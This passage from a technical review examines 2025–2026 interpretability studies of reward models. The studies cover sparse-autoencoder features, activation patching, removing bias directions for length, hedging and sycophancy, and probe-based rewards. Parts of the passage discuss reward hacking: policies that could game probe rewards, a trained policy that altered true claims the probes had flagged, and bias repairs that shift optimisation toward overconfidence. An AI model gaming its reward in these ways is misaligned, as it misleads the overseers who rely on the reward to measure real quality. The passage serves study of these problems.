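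Zhang and colleagues call RM-Bench out-of-distribution, but they used it to label and choose features, not to measure accuracy. RewardBench 2 also differs from the training comparisons, so the score of 73.6 is some evidence about unfamiliar prompts and answers. These experiments did not include training a policy on SARM, so they provide no evidence about policy-induced shift.

### SparseRM: 256 directions and a small head

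Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, wanted a reward model that is cheap to train. They left the language model unchanged and used autoencoders that other researchers had already published. For each feature they calculated

separation = share of preferred answers on which it is active − share of rejected answers on which it is active

A feature active on 30% of preferred answers and 5% of rejected ones has a separation of 0.25. The method keeps the 128 features with the highest separation and the 128 with the lowest. A small network takes the dot products of the language model's activations with these 256 feature directions and outputs the score. Only this network needs training, and it has 0.13 million parameters, while the reward models in the comparison train between 39 and 108 million.

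The *SparseRM* preprint (2025) lists features selected for judging truthfulness, with labels such as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement". Four of the ten most prominent features had labels related to judging whether a statement is correct. But SparseRM's scores are harder to explain than SARM's. Its small network is not linear, so a feature has no fixed reward weight. The dot product with a feature's direction can also be large when that feature is inactive, because other features may point partly in the same direction.

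The table shows how often the reward model chose the right answer on two safety datasets and one truthfulness dataset, with different inputs to the small network.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Dot products with the selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
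| All the layer's activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

A few hundred random directions in the model's activations predict these preferences with accuracy within three points of SparseRM's selected directions. Most of SparseRM's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on having found meaningful features.

One of Liu and colleagues' tests involves distribution shift. They used each reward model to filter pairs of answers written by a language model, trained the language model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation, and repeated this for up to five rounds. SparseRM led to slightly better language models than the version that used all the activations, although that version was slightly more accurate on ordinary test data. The language models trained with SparseRM scored 79.9% against 78.7% on SafeRLHF, 60.4% against 59.5% on Red-Teaming and 65.2% against 64.9% on TruthfulQA. With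 1,000 test examples in each safety data set, the standard error of a single safety figure is about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to their finding that the new answers resembled the training data more closely in SparseRM's 256 numbers than in the full activations. This may mean that the selected features are stable, or that they don't capture what has changed. Suppose a training answer has activations (1, 0, 0) and a new one has (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is only 0.32. If a reward model uses only the first two numbers, the similarity is 1 and the change cannot affect its output. Whether that is good depends on whether the third number matters to the true reward.

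### What a feature list leaves out

The features of an autoencoder added to a finished reward model do not account for the whole score. The remainder is u·(h − ĥ), the reconstruction error multiplied by the head. In the earlier example with u = (3, 1), the features gave activations of (1, 2) and a score of 5. If the real activations were (1.2, 2), the real score would be 5.6. An error of (−0.1, 0.3) would be a larger distance than this one but would not change the score. Autoencoders are trained to make that distance small, which doesn't necessarily preserve the score.

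In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reward models based on Llama 3.1 by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, without removing any feature. In the first ten layers, this moved the reward by between 0.65 and 1.14 points on average, and the errors were much worse in later layers. If two answers have equal scores, shifting one by 1 point changes the Bradley–Terry probability from 50% to 73%, although shifts that affect both equally cancel out. The autoencoders came from the original language model, and Sun and colleagues suggest that reward training had changed the later layers most. The 2024 researchers trained their autoencoders on the reward model itself but also had trouble with layer 20. They suggested training autoencoders to preserve differences in reward as well as activations.

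A list can also miss features that matter only in a new setting. In SARM, the slope of the score with respect to weight wᵢ is the feature's activation zᵢ, so the preference data never adjust the weight of a feature that is inactive in every training comparison. When a policy later writes answers that activate the feature, this unadjusted weight still raises or lowers their scores. The unvisited cells in McKinney and colleagues' grid world got their false rewards in a similar way. Researchers are also unlikely to have labelled such a feature, because they label features from texts that activate them. If the autoencoder has no direction for a new concept, the concept's effect becomes part of the reconstruction error.

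Finally, features can interact. Suppose a reward model subtracts 4 points from answers that are both confident and wrong, and nothing from answers that are only one or the other. Removing either feature raises the score by 4, so the separate effects add up to 8 points, twice the actual penalty. If either feature alone were enough to trigger the same penalty, removing one at a time would change nothing, and both would seem unimportant. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which features are involved but not how they relate.

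Interactions also make repairs harder. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can redirect optimisation towards other false cues correlated with length, such as agreeing with the user and sounding confident. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that existing methods of editing reward models correct only biases that someone has named in advance.

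### Single neurons again

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for single neurons, rather than sparse features, whose activity was strongly correlated with known biases, such as a preference for longer responses. Suppressing fewer than 2% of all neurons made the reward models less sensitive to several biases without lowering their general performance. Most of the neurons involved were in early layers.

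In late 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood directly. An Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This work reopened the question of whether neurons are a better unit than learned directions, but it concerns general language models rather than reward models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that larger models need many more neurons for each token, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

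## Testing whether feature directions drive the score, 2026

A sparse autoencoder gives a list of feature directions and the weight that a reward model's head puts on each. To find out whether the score depends on a direction or a layer, researchers have to change its activations and check whether the score changes. In 2026 they did this with several widely used language reward models, and one group used a language model's internal features as the reward.

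### Splitting a score by layer

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for examining reward models from the inside and applies it to two models with 8 billion parameters, an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers with two components per layer. The *attention* component moves information between tokens (words or parts of words), and the *MLP* processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so the final activations h at the last token are a sum:

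h = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + … + attention₃₂ + MLP₃₂

The embedding is the token's initial representation. The head computes the score as w·h + b, where w contains its weights and b is a constant. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

score = w·embedding + w·attention₁ + w·MLP₁ + … + w·MLP₃₂ + b

Each term is the attribution of one component. If w is (3, −1) and the last MLP adds (2, 1) to the activations, its attribution is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 points. The last layer matters most by this measure. In each category of answer pairs that Nadaf ranked, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs.

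The split is exact for w·h + b, but neither model outputs exactly this score. Both models rescale h before applying the head, and the split omits this step. ArmoRM also combines 19 heads in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single w. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 instead.

### Swapping activations between two answers

Attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the score. Suppose an early component detects that an answer is wrong and writes this along a direction that the head ignores. A later component reads that direction and subtracts 4 points from the score. Attribution gives −4 to the later component and 0 to the early one, although the penalty requires both.

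Patching can reveal the early component's role. The library runs the reward model on both answers in a preference pair. It then reruns the model on the preferred answer, replacing one component's output with that component's output on the rejected answer, and measures the change in w·h. In the example, if only the rejected answer is wrong, patching either component lowers the score by 4.

Nadaf patched all 64 components on one pair from each of three categories and compared the ranking by patching effect with the ranking by attribution. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exact opposites.

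| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Patching had the largest effects in the first two MLPs, at 30.3 and 11.5 points, and almost no effect in late MLPs. Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance, and suggests that the network can do without a late MLP because parallel paths compensate.

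The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The table covers only three pairs, and patching every component takes about half an hour per pair. Even a very small p-value computed from the 64 components of one pair is little evidence about other pairs.

Patching an early component is also a blunt intervention. The first MLP's output at each position depends heavily on the word there, and the library replaces that output at every position the two texts share. The later layers therefore receive much of the rejected answer, mixed with the embeddings of the preferred one. Swapping in the whole rejected answer would change the score only by the gap between the two answers, which averaged 6.4 points in this category. The patch had an effect of 30.3 points, which suggests that the mixture put the network into a state that neither answer would produce on its own.

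Parallel paths cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no layer comes after it. Replacing its output at the last token must change w·h by exactly the difference between its attributions for the two answers, so a component at the top of the attribution ranking should also have a large patching effect.

The disagreement more likely comes from differences in answer length. The library copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the preferred text has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the last 20 tokens of the preferred text keep their original activations. The head uses only the last token's activations, so patching the last MLP doesn't change the score, whatever that MLP's role. Patching an early component still has an effect, because attention carries the change forward to the last token. Testing pairs of equal length, or aligning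 the two final tokens before the swap, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of patching one component also includes its interactions with others. In the language model GPT-2, these interactions made some components look more important than they were and hid others completely. Even a well-aligned patch is therefore an imperfect standard, and neither ranking in Nadaf's comparison can be treated as correct and used to judge the other.

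### Straight lines from a linear head

Nadaf also tested directions for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging. For each concept, the library averages the difference in activations between texts with and without it, and scales the result to a unit vector v. It then adds αv to the activations and records the score. As α went from −2 to 2, Skywork's score rose in a nearly straight line, by about 1 point per unit of α for agreement. Nadaf takes this as a strong signal that the model represents agreement as a linear direction.

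By default, however, the library adds v at the final layer, where only the rescaling and the head remain. Apart from the rescaling,

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

This is a straight line for any v, even a random one. Its slope is the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and v, so dividing each slope by its cosine should always give the length of w. The result is 2.95 for agreement (1.002/0.340), 2.90 for hedging (0.711/0.245), and between 2.82 and 2.94 for the other four. The lines therefore show little more than that the head is linear. Adding v at an early layer would be a real test, because the layers above could respond to it in any way.

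The directions' labels are also doubtful. The confidence direction raises Skywork's score by 0.77 points per unit and the hedging direction raises it by 0.71, even though the two concepts are near opposites. The directions probably share something that has little to do with either concept.

### Removing a direction from the score

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also worked at the final layer, but their aim was to repair the score. They tested five reward models: an old one based on DeBERTa, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and three from the Skywork V2 series, including the leader on RewardBench 2. For each bias they collected answers with and without some feature, such as extra length. They subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other and scaled the result to a direction p of length 1. They then removed everything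 that lay along p, as Hilton and colleagues had done with the buzzsaw direction in CoinRun:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

With a linear head, the new score is

w·h′ + b = w·h + b − (w·p)(p·h)

The factor w·p is the direction's reward weight, and p·h is how far the answer's activations extend along it. If w is (1, −2) and the length direction p is (0.6, 0.8), then w·p is −1, so the score falls by one point for each unit the activations extend along p.

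| Answer | Activations h | Score | p·h | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | (4, 1) | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Correct and wordy | (5.8, 3.4) | −1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Incorrect and concise | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Before the removal, the wordy correct answer scores lower than the incorrect one. Afterward, it scores the same as the concise correct answer, and both score higher than the incorrect one. Replacing the head's weights with w − (w·p)p would have the same effect, so the method amounts to a small edit of the head that leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

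Fein and colleagues measured length bias using school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one padded to nearly 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the removal.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
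|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI, 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised wordiness, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the usual preference for long answers. Removing the length direction clearly helped three of them. DeBERTa gave long answers higher scores whether or not it could judge the mathematics. Without the length direction, it did slightly worse than chance on both kinds of answer.

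Hedging was a larger problem. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a plainly stated wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the removal, the average penalty for each model was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The removal also weakened a preference that the models should keep, for a correct answer stated directly over the same answer with a hedge. On one set of mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama could answer, it preferred the direct version every time before the removal and 60% of the time afterwards.

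The researchers tested for position bias by moving the correct option around a multiple-choice list. After the repair, DeBERTa's accuracy varied much less with the option's position, but Skywork-Llama's varied about as much as before.

Removing a whole direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model preferred high confidence where it could identify the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model. For Skywork-Llama, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing only half of each component did no harm. The best amount to remove differed between models, so a developer would need labelled examples to choose it.

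### Biases that resist removal

Sycophancy was harder to repair. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the answer that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction often reduced this but also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one benchmark, harmful agreement in the larger Skywork-Qwen model fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while helpful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

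A possible reason is that the correction in the new score, (w·p)(p·h), depends only on how far an answer extends along the agreement direction p. If agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one both move the activations along p, the correction treats them alike. Fein and colleagues checked this by training a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Given one example of each, it would identify them correctly 49% to 77% of the time, depending on the reward model (chance is 50%). When the task was to distinguish long answers from short ones, the figure was 84% to 100%.

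They also place model style among the biases that resist removal. The reward models scored answers higher or lower when their wording was typical of particular language models, with correlations averaging about 0.1 but reaching 0.37. The evidence that this bias resists removal is weaker. A classifier could detect style 66% to 85% of the time, and this fell to between 53% and 62% after the researchers removed one direction, much the same pattern as for length.

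### New prompts, new answers and a trained policy

A direction learned from mathematics answers might not represent length elsewhere, so Fein and colleagues tested the repaired models on RewardBench 2. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy over the five models from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. Their statistical test could rule out only a loss of 5 points or more, about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark.

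The repair could preserve accuracy but no longer work as intended. It did work for DeBERTa, where the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 in the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues expected this rise because the repair removes a penalty on long answers. But these models already scored longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, perhaps because the longer answers were better. A penalty measured on padded mathematics answers may therefore be a poor guide to how the models treat length in general.

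The hedging direction transferred more clearly. In 257 cases where removing it changed the preferred answer, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain than the previously preferred ones (3.3 versus 2.4 out of 10).

Fein and colleagues also tried best-of-64 sampling, which comes closer to optimisation. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but DeBERTa accounted for all of the gain. On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, selecting answers with the repaired scores gave better results than selecting with the originals for four reward models. It gave worse results for the AllenAI model, where answers selected with the repaired scores won 46% of comparisons. The researchers computed new length directions for this test from other AlpacaEval prompts, so it covers new prompts of a familiar kind and does not show whether the directions from mathematics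 would have worked.

None of these tests trained a policy. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trained one using a simpler repair that subtracts points for every token. A 3-billion-parameter language model learned to write shorter answers, 170 tokens instead of 204. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training on the same reward model without the penalty had caused neither change. Reward models tend to mark down hedging as a lack of confidence, and the penalty also subtracts points for the tokens a hedge uses, so dropping hedges raises the score in two ways.

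### Features as the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used internal features to supply the reward rather than to repair an existing one. They wanted to train the language model Gemma 3 12B to correct false claims in its own long answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could check claims by searching the web, but using it throughout training was too expensive. Instead, they had Gemini label a large set of examples once, then trained small networks called probes to predict its labels from Gemma's activations. Most of these probes combine activations from many tokens, so they do not correspond to single directions.

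During training, two probes find factual claims in an answer and flag those that are probably false. The policy reviews each flagged claim and keeps, corrects or withdraws it. Two more probes estimate the probability that a correction or withdrawal has solved the problem, and the policy's reward is based on this estimate. The original Gemma also acts as a judge, and vague or unreadable corrections receive no reward or a small penalty.

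After 360 training steps, the complete system, which chose among 32 attempts at each correction, left 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 percentage points to the policy making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 to the corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of the benefit did not require training, since the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 30%.

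A policy could in principle learn to earn high rewards without correcting anything. Prasad and colleagues made this harder by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processed the policy's text. The policy could therefore influence the probes only through what it wrote, not by changing its own activations.

The features seem to have stayed reliable throughout this training. Of the false claims the probes caught, the policy properly corrected or withdrew about 17% before training and 48–56% afterwards, according to Gemini's grades. True success therefore rose while the policy was optimising the probes' estimates. In one run, the researchers also ran the probes on the trained policy's own activations to choose among corrections, and the success rate hardly changed. They caution that more optimisation might still break the link between the probes' estimates and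 true success. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent mistakes it made would be hard to detect.

Training had one bad effect. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept the claim 29% to 43% of the time, but the trained policy almost never did. The policy learned to change these claims because the reward gave no credit for keeping a flagged claim. There was about one such false alarm per answer, and the 58% figure already includes the resulting harm. Even perfect correction probes would not have prevented this fault, because it came from how the researchers turned the probes' outputs into a reward.

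In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) proposes using a reward model's internals to direct further training. A developer would look for groups of neurons that respond mainly to rare inputs, confirm their role by patching, and then train on more examples that activate them. Liu reports no experiments, and the idea that reward models process rare inputs in separate groups of neurons remains a hypothesis.

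### From familiar data to new data

Suppose a developer has found a length direction using mathematics answers and wants to claim that it affects scores for legal advice. At the last layer, part of the claim holds automatically, because the factor w·p in the term (w·p)(p·h) depends only on the head's weights and the direction, so it is the same for every text. The other factor, p·h, depends on the text, and on legal answers it may vary with something other than length.

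The developer therefore needs legal answers that differ in length but as little as possible in other ways. If the direction is in an earlier layer, its effect on the score can also change. Both doubts arose about the coin direction in CoinRun, and nobody resolved them. Intervening on the new inputs would test whether the effect has changed, provided that the resulting activations are ones the network could plausibly reach.

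The direction also has to account for enough of the score to matter. For two answers A and B, its share of the gap is

(w·p)(p·h(A) − p·h(B)) / (score of A − score of B)

If A leads by 5 points and the direction contributes 0.5 of them, removing the direction leaves A ahead by 4.5, so something else accounts for most of A's lead.

Claims about a trained policy need one more check, because a direction's relationship with the true reward can change when the policy does. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this with a simple model. An answer's score is the sum of its length, confidence and quality, each measured relative to an average answer, and the true reward is quality alone. The three are independent in the test data, so removing length from the score looks like an obvious improvement. If the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution and β is the weight of the KL penalty, removing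 length changes the trained policy's true reward by

−(covariance of length and quality in the starting policy's answers) / β

With β = 1 and a covariance of −0.5, the true reward rises by 0.5. With a covariance of 0.5, it falls by 0.5, because rewarding length had also improved the answers. The reward model, the repair and the test data are the same in both cases, so no measurement on those data could distinguish the two cases, even with access to the true reward.

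The paper recommends comparing policies optimised on the original score with policies optimised on the repaired score, using best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and repeating this with at least two starting policies. The comparison should cover the true reward and features that the repair did not target, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published repair methods in the paper's survey was published with enough of these results to establish that it removed a bias without creating another.
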